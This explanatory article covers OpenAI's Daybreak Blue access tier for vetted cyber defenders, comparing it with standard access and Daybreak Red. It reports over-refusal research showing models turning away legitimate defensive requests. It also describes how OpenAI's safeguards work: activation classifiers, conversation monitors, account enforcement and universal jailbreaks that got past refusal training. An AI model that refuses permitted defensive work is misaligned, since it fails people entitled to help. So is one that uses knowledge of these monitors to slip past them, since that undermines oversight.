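# Daybreak Blue: OpenAI's general access tier for verified cyber defenders

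## Why OpenAI gives some security workers looser limits

Daybreak Blue is an access tier for computer security workers in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber defense program. OpenAI vets the people and organizations that apply, and those it approves get fewer refusals than ordinary customers when they ask some of its general-purpose models about malware or software flaws. The tier covers only defensive work, on systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. OpenAI announced it on August 10, 2026, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), together with a second tier, Daybreak Red, which adds cyber-specialized models that have further training for security work and also refuse less of it.

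Blue is the lower of the two tiers and Red the higher, though some descriptions reverse them. Blue is above only standard access, the ordinary use of OpenAI's models with all the usual cyber safeguards on. Defenders approved for Blue need a separate approval and stronger verification to use Red, according to OpenAI's help page for the program. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, also uses "higher" for the tier with the more advanced cyber model, which is Red.

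### Flaws, exploits and fixes

In a case from OpenAI's August announcement, its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They found a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make a system do something its owner never allowed. The flaw was in V8's compiler, which turns JavaScript into fast machine code. When the compiler converted certain values to whole numbers, it skipped a safety check, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in an array, the compiler could wrongly treat the position as inside the array and leave out the usual test. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects.

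An exploit is the code or procedure that puts such a flaw to use. A proof of concept is an exploit, often a minimal one, written to show that the flaw is real. In V8, one flaw gave an attacker only limited access, because the engine keeps its memory in a walled-off area, or sandbox, and escaping it generally takes a second vulnerability. GPT-5.6-Cyber found that second vulnerability too. An exploit chain uses two or more flaws in sequence.

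Google did not know about the flaw when OpenAI's researchers found it, which made it a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker has had zero days to fix. The researchers checked the finding and reported it to Google before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Google then wrote a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, and the flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.

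A defender's goal is to patch the flaw, which can be slow. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI observed that a vulnerability report protects nobody. Someone has to work out whether an attacker could really use the flaw, find the affected systems, write the fix and deploy it. The first step may well require an exploit, and testing the fix may require one too.

The tier names come from the roles that security teams take. A red team plays the attacker, with the owner's permission, to find weak points before real attackers do. A blue team defends by watching for intrusions, investigating them and repairing the damage. OpenAI's tiers match these roles only loosely, since OpenAI lists "generalized blue teaming" among the uses of standard access, which requires no approval.

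### The same request from either side

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may be a developer who wants to fix the code, or an intruder who has obtained someone else's code and wants a way in. The model cannot check whose code it is. Requests like this are dual-use, because a good answer (a list of the flaws and where they are) helps both people equally.

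A request for help stealing passwords is malicious on almost any reading, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse it. Other requests are ambiguous, and closer reading of the prompt won't resolve them because defense and offense often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Refusing an ambiguous request fails a developer with a legitimate need, but answering it may help an intruder.

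OpenAI considers the user as well as the prompt. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that risk depends on the model, who is using it, what trust signals surround that user and how much access they have. Verifying a user's identity provides evidence that no prompt contains, though that evidence is limited because someone with a genuine passport can still attack a neighbor's network.

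### The High and Critical thresholds

The damage from a wrong guess depends on what the model can do. OpenAI tracks this under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The framework's second version (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity.

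A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It may do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model reaches Critical, the upper threshold, if it has either of two abilities. The first is using tools to find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Roughly, a High model makes familiar kinds of attack easier and more frequent, while a Critical model makes possible a kind of attack with no ready precedent.

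OpenAI may release a High model to the public once it has strong enough safeguards against misuse. For a Critical model, the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This wording may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

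GPT-5.6 Sol was the leading general-purpose model in Blue when the tier opened. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates it High, along with the cheaper Terra and Luna models. On August 7, OpenAI repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Sol had not reached Critical. That post was mainly about another model, Astra, for which OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical. (On September 1, *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model.) Within four days, the company held back Astra over its hacking ability and loosened the limits on other models. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* acknowledged that this looked like a reversal but denied that it was one. The ratings support that view, because both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber were below Critical, the level Astra might have reached.

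The High rating largely explains why a program like Daybreak exists. It requires OpenAI to put safeguards on models that anyone can use, and because some requests are ambiguous, those safeguards will block some honest users.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level, and promised a "trusted access" program for people working on cyber defense.

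The program began on February 5, 2026, as a pilot named Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day, and Fortune (2026) reported that chief executipve Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. Individuals who verified their identity could work on security tasks with less friction. Teams that needed even more permissive models could express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme.

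On April 14 OpenAI announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added more tiers, and customers in the highest ones could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra security training and fewer refusals.

A simpler scheme followed, with three levels: GPT-5.5 by default, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced the scheme on May 7, and it was still in force in mid-June, when OpenAI described it on its help page. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. It was not much more skilled than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every security test.

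OpenAI illustrated the differences between access levels with a known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. The user first asks for a proof of concept that exploits the flaw, with documentation. By default, either a safeguard flags the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asks to test the exploit on a live target by running a harmless command that prints the name of the operating system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and suggests checks that don't involve an exploit, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack workflow. OpenAI chose these examples itself, so they show the limits it intended but not how reliably the models follow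 them.

OpenAI announced Daybreak on May 11 in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. As that headline implies, OpenAI was responding to its rival Anthropic, whose Mythos had dominated talk of AI-powered defense for months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026). Daybreak combined the three access levels with Codex Security, an OpenAI tool that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes, and brought in security companies as partners. Trusted Access for Cyber still handles the vetting within Daybreak, and OpenAI now also calls it Daybreak Access.

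### The complaint about refusals

Defenders still complained that the models refused their requests. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that restrictions meant to prevent harm had "historically created friction for good-faith work". A month later, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured the problem using 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer networks. Frontier language models refused defensive requests that contained security-sensitive keywords at 2.72 times the rate of neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They refused most often where defenders most needed help, rejecting 43.8% of requests for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis.

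In the study's oddest result, models refused more often when users stated outright that they had authority to do the task. The study attributes this to models treating such a justification as a sign of an adversary. This is plausible, since an attacker would say the same thing, but it leaves an honest defender with nothing useful to add to the prompt. That is a fair argument for establishing authority outside the conversation. The study came out before GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so its percentages don't show how often those models refused.

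By August, many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that OpenAI's commercial models have filters that block most cybersecurity prompts. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's guidance, which recommends standard access for secure code review, patching and threat modeling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system).

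On August 10, OpenAI responded to two complaints. Blue addresses the first, which concerned the checks outside the model that screen requests. OpenAI admitted that these "can also block legitimate defensive work". The second came from security researchers who had run into "persistent refusals" even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model of the spring. That model completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests, such as building exploit chains, in OpenAI's internal test. OpenAI addressed this with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0% and is part of Red. Blue would therefore do little for researchers whose requests the model itself refuses.

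### How the three levels became two tiers

The August announcement changed the names of the access tiers more than their structure. The default level became standard access, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access became Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber became part of Red.

| Level from May 7, 2026 | Place from August 10, 2026 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | Standard access | Secure code review, patching, threat modeling |
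| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Daybreak Blue | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, malware analysis, writing rules to detect intrusions, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | Red teaming, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), exploit development |

OpenAI made the match for Red explicit in August, when it labeled GPT-5.5-Cyber "Daybreak Red" in a comparison of the models' answers. The match between Blue and the middle level is inferred from their descriptions. OpenAI recommended both as the starting point for most defenders, in nearly the same words and for nearly the same tasks. The listed uses changed slightly. Blue's now include incident response (containing and investigating a break-in), and the top tier's no longer include threat hunting (searching for undetected intruders).

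When OpenAI introduced the new names, it stopped tying each access level to a particular model. It can now add new models to a tier or leave them out. By late November, it was applying Blue's reduced refusals to some of its general-purpose models but not to the newest.

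## What Daybreak Blue includes, compared with standard access and Daybreak Red

Every model available through Daybreak Blue is also available with standard access, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. Blue differs from standard access in how these models respond to requests about things like exploits or malware samples. OpenAI reserves all of its cyber-specialized models for Daybreak Red.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
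|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | Required | Separate, with stronger verification |
| General-purpose models | Standard safeguards on all | Reduced refusals on some, standard safeguards on the rest | Reduced refusals on all supported models |
| Cyber-specialized models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval; GPT-5.5-Cyber for existing users |
| Intended work | Secure code review, patching, threat modeling, general blue teaming | Sorting vulnerabilities by urgency, secure code review, malware analysis, writing detection rules, incident response, checking patches | Advanced authorized security assessments, controlled vulnerability research |

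The intended uses come from OpenAI's help page as of November 30, 2026. The page lists secure code review under both standard access and Blue, so a team that only wants to check its own code for flaws can start without approval.

By the end of November, Daybreak also included a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One component of the plugin is called Daybreak Red Team, but it is not the Red tier, since OpenAI offers Blue and Red for work outside the plugin.

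### What Red adds

Every organization with Red approval can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires an approval separate from Red approval, as well as extra security setup. By default, customers who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API (the interface their software uses to send requests to a model) must register the internet addresses they will use, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on February 1, 2027. Red also loosens restrictions on the newest general-purpose models, which Blue alone does not do. Individuals can't apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception.

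For the most aggressive requests, Blue is much closer to standard access than to Red. In an internal OpenAI test reported in August, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test includes requests for ways to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a machine. Blue isn't meant for most of what the test covers, so the 2.0% doesn't show how it handles malware analysis or patch checking.

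One published example is a request for a macOS tool that bypasses prompts from Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the request with and without Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

Red's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and worse on others. It scored higher on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent turns known vulnerabilities into working exploits, and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue scored higher on ExploitBench, where the agent must develop a flaw in V8 into a full exploit with more of the browser's defenses left on. That result is for the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber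 sometimes writing shorter reports.

Oddly, the model that completes 2.0% of advanced requests also leads on building exploits, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps a prepared benchmark looks less like an attack than a bare request for an exploit chain does. A team that moves from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber gets a model that agrees to far more requests but is more skilled at only some tasks.

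The Blue model can also take in more than three times as much code at once as the Red model. OpenAI's developer pages for the two tiers' August models, *Daybreak Blue* and *Daybreak Red*, list maximum inputs of 922,000 tokens (fragments of text, often short words) for Blue's GPT-5.6 Sol and 272,000 for Red's GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### Which models Blue covers

OpenAI has released several general-purpose models since Blue opened with GPT-5.6 Sol in August. This was the tier's coverage on November 30:

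| General-purpose model | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier supported models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |

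On November 21, the help page listed GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra under standard safeguards for all Blue users. By November 30, OpenAI had added the exception in the third row, which lets a user with only Blue switched on get reduced refusals on these three models if their workspace (an organization's shared ChatGPT and Codex account) or API organization has Red approval. This would help an analyst with Blue at a bank whose red team already has Red, but not one at a firm approved only for Blue, or most people who applied as individuals.

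OpenAI had promised more than this for Astra. On September 1, it said that a small group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced security work, and that access through Blue would follow. On November 21, the help page still said that OpenAI was working on reducing Astra's refusals for Blue customers, but that sentence was gone by November 30. OpenAI's troubleshooting page still had it on November 28, though the company had last updated that page nine days earlier. The help pages don't make clear whether the exception for organizations with Red approval is a first step toward the wider promise or a replacement for it.

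Astra differs from the models in the first two rows in one documented respect, its Critical rating, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated when the model was released on September 3. Much of the evidence for the rating came from exploit development. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On that version, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit chain.

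Security experts also directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an exploit chain that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened an HTML file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to root, which has full control.

OpenAI linked the launch restrictions to this ability. It said it was being especially careful because Astra's cybersecurity capabilities had grown so much, and that the safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. That explains why Blue users had to wait in September, but not why they were still waiting in late November. OpenAI gives no reason on its help pages for leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra or the two GPT-6.2 models, and it would be a guess to say that it rates all of these Critical.

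OpenAI notes that its September results reflect what Astra can do with Blue access. The company evidently had a Blue configuration of Astra before the model's release and chose not to offer it widely.

### Newer model or fewer refusals

A Blue user whose organization lacks Red therefore has to choose between a newer model and fewer refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are newer, but Blue doesn't reduce refusals on either. It does on GPT-6 Sol, which is two releases behind GPT-6.2 Sol. Age alone doesn't determine which models refuse Blue users less, since Blue doesn't reduce refusals on GPT-6 Astra, which is from the same generation as GPT-6 Sol.

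The better model for a Blue user depends on the task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reported that, at launch, the broadly released version of Astra would review code for security and write patches but refused to create proof-of-concept exploits. A Blue user therefore loses little by using Astra for code review, but the older GPT-6 Sol is more likely to help with a proof of concept. An analyst can use Astra to look for suspicious code and GPT-6 Sol to show that a flaw is real, though each handover takes time and GPT-6 Sol may fail where Astra would have succeeded.

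This fits poorly with the August announcement, which presented Blue as access to "frontier general-purpose models" with safeguards fitted to defensive work. That description was accurate when GPT-5.6 Sol was at the frontier, but it was out of date by late November, when a defender who wanted fewer refusals on the newest models had to work for an organization with Red access.

### How a team turns Blue on

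After OpenAI approves an organization, the Daybreak controls appear in its settings, all turned off, so approval alone changes nothing that users would see. Someone at the organization then has to decide who gets Blue, and in most cases the user also has to request it.

For people who sign in to Codex or ChatGPT, the workspace owner decides who can use Blue. OpenAI advises the owner to leave Daybreak off in the workspace's default settings and turn Blue on only for a particular role, such as "security analysts". The change takes about 10 minutes to take effect. In the Codex app, the user must then switch on a Daybreak toggle in the advanced model picker. The toggle is off by default, and the user gets standard safeguards until it is switched on. People who use Codex from the command line type `/daybreak` instead.

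The API is controlled separately, so enabling Blue through one route does not enable it through the other. Only an owner of the API organization can turn Blue on; owning the project is not enough. Blue must be enabled for a named project because the default project that comes with every account is not eligible. The change can take 15 minutes, and requests must use a key from the enabled project.

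Each API request can also include the setting `access_programs.cyber`. Developers set it to `daybreak_blue` to request Blue's reduced refusals, `daybreak_red` to use the cyber-specialized models, or `standard` to keep the usual safeguards. For GPT-6 Sol, the right value is `daybreak_blue` even when the organization has Red.

OpenAI explained that a request that leaves the setting out receives the highest Daybreak tier available with models before GPT-6.1 Terra, and standard safeguards beginning with Terra. The later default is more cautious, because software that never mentions Daybreak can't get loosened safeguards by accident. However, a team that omits the setting and moves its code to a newer model may start seeing refusals for no obvious reason.

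The access tier does not select the model. Users have to choose the cyber-specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, by name. A request that carries `daybreak_red` but names GPT-6 Sol does not go to GPT-6 Cyber.

In August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red used different models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the API version of the two tiers to August 7, three days before the public announcement. Each tier had an alias, a name that stands in for whichever model OpenAI assigns to it. `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest` pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Red alias pointed to GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI said it would point both aliases to newer models as these joined the program and change the prices to match.

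Administration also took more steps. An organization's administrator had to enable Daybreak for a project and then the specific model, and OpenAI told customers to create a new key or refresh the old one after each change.

Under the alias scheme, a Blue customer would have moved to the next Daybreak model automatically. Under the later scheme, customers pick any model they have access to. This is more flexible, but a user can now mistakenly have Blue switched on while using a model it doesn't affect, which the alias prevented. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock kept the older arrangement, and its identifier for Blue still contained "5.6-sol" at the end of November.

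### Prices

Blue carries no surcharge on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's late-October rate card for large companies listed the model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with or without Blue. OpenAI's *Flagship models* described this as a promotional price that would run until November 30. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much, at $2 and $10, and the rate card listed no separate Blue price for it. GPT-6.1 Sol also cost $2 and $10, but Blue alone doesn't reduce its refusals. A defender who stays with GPT-6 Sol to get fewer refusals therefore pays the same rates.

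The cyber-specialized models are much more expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists that model at $12.50 for input and $75 for output. GPT-6 Cyber costs $20 for input and $100 for output, twice the price of Astra and ten times that of GPT-6 Sol. A team whose work fits within Blue has a financial reason to stay there, besides avoiding the extra vetting.

### One request, two models

Suppose an analyst works for a company that has Blue approval but not Red, and the workspace owner has enabled Blue for the analyst's role. The company runs a website built with React Server Components, and the analyst wants to check that a patch for CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in that tool, works. The analyst asks Codex for a proof of concept that exploits the flaw, to run only on a local test copy. OpenAI suggests almost the same request to new customers to test their access.

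The analyst first sends the request to GPT-6 Sol with the Daybreak toggle off. Standard safeguards apply, so the model will probably decline and offer safer help, much as in OpenAI's React example from May.

With the toggle on, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer requests. In OpenAI's example of a successful result, the model builds a local proof of concept that leaves a marker on the vulnerable version, while the patched version rejects the same input. This would give the analyst good evidence that the patch works. OpenAI describes this as one possible outcome and does not guarantee it.

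If the analyst now tries GPT-6.2 Astra, standard safeguards apply whether the toggle is on or off, because Blue does not cover this model. A refusal is again likely, and someone who doesn't know the coverage table could easily mistake a refusal with the toggle on for a fault. The wording of the refusal won't help much in identifying the cause, since OpenAI warns that a refusal can come from the wrong model, an old key, a missing approval or a real policy limit.

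If the company later received Red approval, the analyst could get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra with only Blue enabled. GPT-6.2 Astra would keep refusing as before until the workspace owner also enabled Red for the analyst.

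## Which safeguards Blue removes and which remain

Blue mainly loosens system-level safeguards, which work outside the model and may block a security request, slow it down or send it to another model. If a request gets through, the model itself may still decline to help, which is called a model-level refusal. Blue can therefore help a lot with some requests and hardly at all with others.

OpenAI used both kinds of safeguard from the start of the program. In February, OpenAI said that automated classifiers would look for signs of suspicious activity, in addition to the models' own refusal training. (A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, such as harmless and possibly harmful.)

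Users can often tell a system-level check from a model-level refusal by what appears on the screen. When a system-level check interrupts GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the user sees a notice about additional safety checks that take extra time. If the answer passes, it continues; otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown", according to OpenAI's guide to these notices. Software that uses the API may instead get an error with the code `cyber_policy`. A model-level refusal is an ordinary written reply, often with an offer of safer help.

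### The layers on GPT-5.6 Sol

The innermost layer is refusal training. OpenAI trained Sol to follow a cyber policy that allows much dual-use work, including teaching, debugging, automating a company's security operations and helping a person look for vulnerabilities in code. The policy forbids building advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. It also forbids some work that an honest researcher might want to do, such as having an autonomous agent search for vulnerabilities for long periods.

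In a test of this training on examples from real use, Sol scored 0.981 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.928, according to the PDF of OpenAI's system card. If the score is the share of answers that were safe, as in the card's biology test, about 2% of Sol's answers were unsafe, compared with about 7% of GPT-5.5's. The card reports how often the models wrongly refused harmless requests about biology but not about cybersecurity, so Sol's higher score could reflect better judgment or just more refusals.

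The next layer works while Sol generates an answer. A language model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, to produce each piece of text. OpenAI trained classifiers to detect patterns in Sol's activations that suggest harmful content is coming. When such a pattern appears, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content. The answer is then blocked or allowed to resume. OpenAI introduced these classifiers with GPT-5.6 and trained them separately for Sol and Terra because activation patterns differ between models.

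A monitor also scans every conversation. A fast classifier first picks out those that touch on cybersecurity or biology. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety, then classifies the threat an answer might pose, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The monitor is stricter than the refusal training because, for users outside the trusted access program, it restricts large-scale vulnerability research by agents and the development of exploit chains even where Sol would have helped. These restrictions are the closest OpenAI has come to specifying what approved users gain.

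On a deliberately difficult set of cases, the monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cyber activity it should have flagged, compared with 94.8% for biology. OpenAI published these figures without a false alarm rate, the number an honest defender would most want to know.

The outermost layer deals with accounts. If an account keeps trying to chain exploits, for example, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand. It may then block more of the account's requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI acknowledges that this "coarse tool" can flag valuable defensive work. OpenAI used the same set of safeguards for its August update of GPT-5.6, according to the card for that update.

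### Ten times as much blocked

OpenAI reported that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. It didn't publish the underlying numbers or estimate how much of the blocked activity was actually harmful, so the increase could come from stopping more attackers, interrupting more honest users, or both. OpenAI conceded that the safeguards can create friction for benign users, and it lets people retry a prompt on a less capable model.

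Security workers probably face more of this friction than other customers, because a malware analyst, for example, may well send requests that look risky all day. A high volume of such requests can trigger additional checks on everything the account sends to Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to security. The checks are temporary, but further requests that look risky extend them.

OpenAI may also temporarily cut off an API customer's whole organization from the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold, according to *Cybersecurity checks*. The company expects this to affect only a small portion of all traffic but gives no figure, and the portion could be large for an individual security team.

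OpenAI has good reason to accept this friction, because Sol's refusal training is weak protection against a determined attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many different requests. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks that can involve hundreds of steps. With no blocking from outside the model, the jailbroken Sol succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as its usual 83.6%. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened its defenses.

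The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success bypassing the safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its testing, often within hours, though OpenAI had told it more about the safeguards than real attackers would know. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected to find more.

These results explain why OpenAI won't loosen the outer layers for everyone. The blogger thezvi argued in *GPT-5.6* that the approach depends on whether OpenAI's classifiers can separate defensive from offensive use well enough. If they could do so perfectly, Blue would add little. OpenAI loosens the classifiers for approved defenders because the classifiers still block some legitimate users.

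### What "removes those guardrails" can mean

OpenAI's descriptions of Blue's effect are hard to reconcile. In the August announcement, OpenAI said that system-level safeguards screen cybersecurity requests and that Blue "removes those guardrails". Axios accordingly described the tier as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. But OpenAI says on its help page that with Blue, "most existing safeguards and usage policies continue to apply", and in its developer documentation it calls Blue's safeguards "calibrated" for defensive work.

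Much of the conflict goes away if "those guardrails" means only the system-level checks on cyber requests. Blue could then remove all of those checks and still leave most safeguards in place, including refusal training and the usage policies. The biology safeguards presumably stay as well, since OpenAI runs a separate access program for biologists.

That reading doesn't fit OpenAI's troubleshooting page, though. There, OpenAI warns approved customers that they may still get system-level safety messages, and says Daybreak can reduce "certain system-level refusal friction", which is a much smaller promise than removing the guardrails.

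A better explanation is that the monitor may still scan an approved defender's conversations but let through answers it would block for an ordinary customer. The July system card supports this. In it, OpenAI says its trusted access programs allow some additional dual-use help but "do not remove monitoring" or permit the highest-risk kinds of assistance.

In May, OpenAI described Blue's predecessor the same way. Approved defenders got fewer refusals from classifiers, but OpenAI said safeguards would still block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third-party systems, and help with avoiding detection or keeping access to a system after a break-in.

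So Blue probably removes the blocks that interfere with approved defensive work, but keeps the monitoring and some other blocks. OpenAI gave this narrower account both before and after August, and only the August wording differs. OpenAI may instead have removed more safeguards in August and restored some by November, but it has not announced any such change.

| Layer on GPT-5.6 Sol | With standard access | With Blue |
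|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Sol declines requests that break the cyber policy | Remains |
| Activation classifiers | Pause an answer that may be harmful, pending a check | OpenAI has not specified |
| Conversation monitor | Scans conversations and blocks high-risk answers | Blocks less dual-use work; monitoring and some blocks remain |
| Account-level enforcement | OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban accounts | Remains, but OpenAI has not said whether the thresholds change |

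The entry for the conversation monitor is an inference from the July system card and the help pages. OpenAI has not published a list of the checks that Blue turns off or the request types that remain blocked. It also has not said whether a Blue user who sends many risky-looking requests can still trigger additional checks on the whole account. Such checks could matter more to a team that does security work all day than how the system treats any single prompt.

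The July card is about GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how far this description applies to GPT-6 Sol, which Blue now also covers. OpenAI notes that its API safeguards differ from those in Codex.

### The Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate

OpenAI has published one measurement of refusals with and without Blue, an internal test called the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests with standard access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, which allows the most thinking before an answer. The comparison does not include GPT-6 Cyber because OpenAI introduced it only on November 5, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

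OpenAI describes the test as a measure of how often models respond, so "completion" here reflects willingness to do a task rather than success at it. A model could presumably score well by writing exploits that don't work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported the results as shares of tasks completed, which could be misread to mean that GPT-5.6-Cyber succeeded at 95% of the work. OpenAI used separate benchmarks to measure skill.

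OpenAI also doesn't say how many requests the test contains. If it contains 400, the difference between 1.5% and 2.0% is two requests, which could easily be chance. The gap between 2.0% and 95.0% is too large to dismiss as chance unless the test was tiny. Readers can be fairly confident that GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses much less than Sol, but not that Blue raised Sol's score at all.

### A model with two gates

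A simple model shows how Blue can do so little on this test and still be useful. Suppose that each request has to pass two gates. The first gate is the system-level checks, and the second is the model's own decision. Then:

share answered = share passing the system checks × share the model accepts

Assume that Blue removes the first gate entirely, and that the model decides in the same way with and without it. With Blue, every request reaches the second gate, so the 2.0% score means that Sol accepts 0.02 of the requests. With standard access, the share answered is 0.015. The share passing the system checks must then be 0.015 ÷ 0.02, or 0.75:

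0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015

Of 1,000 such requests, Sol would refuse 980, and the system checks would stop another 5. Removing the checks would raise the number answered from 15 to 20, but Sol would still refuse the other 980.

The checks let through 75% of the 20 requests that Sol would accept, not necessarily 75% of all the requests in the test. The scores would be the same even if the checks blocked all of the other 980. The 75% would hold for the whole set only if the checks and Sol's refusals were independent, and they probably aren't, since Sol is likely to refuse the same requests that the classifiers flag. OpenAI says that for biology it trained the model separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail together, but it doesn't say this about cybersecurity.

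For ordinary defensive requests, such as analyzing a malware sample or checking a patch, suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% pass the system checks and the model accepts 95%, and that here the two gates do work independently. With standard access, 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of these requests are answered, and removing the system checks raises that to 95%.

| Requests | Share passing system checks | Share the model accepts | Answered with standard access | Answered with Blue |
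|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | 0.75 (inferred) | 0.02 (inferred) | 0.015 (published) | 0.02 (published) |
| Ordinary defensive work | 0.80 (invented) | 0.95 (invented) | 0.76 | 0.95 |

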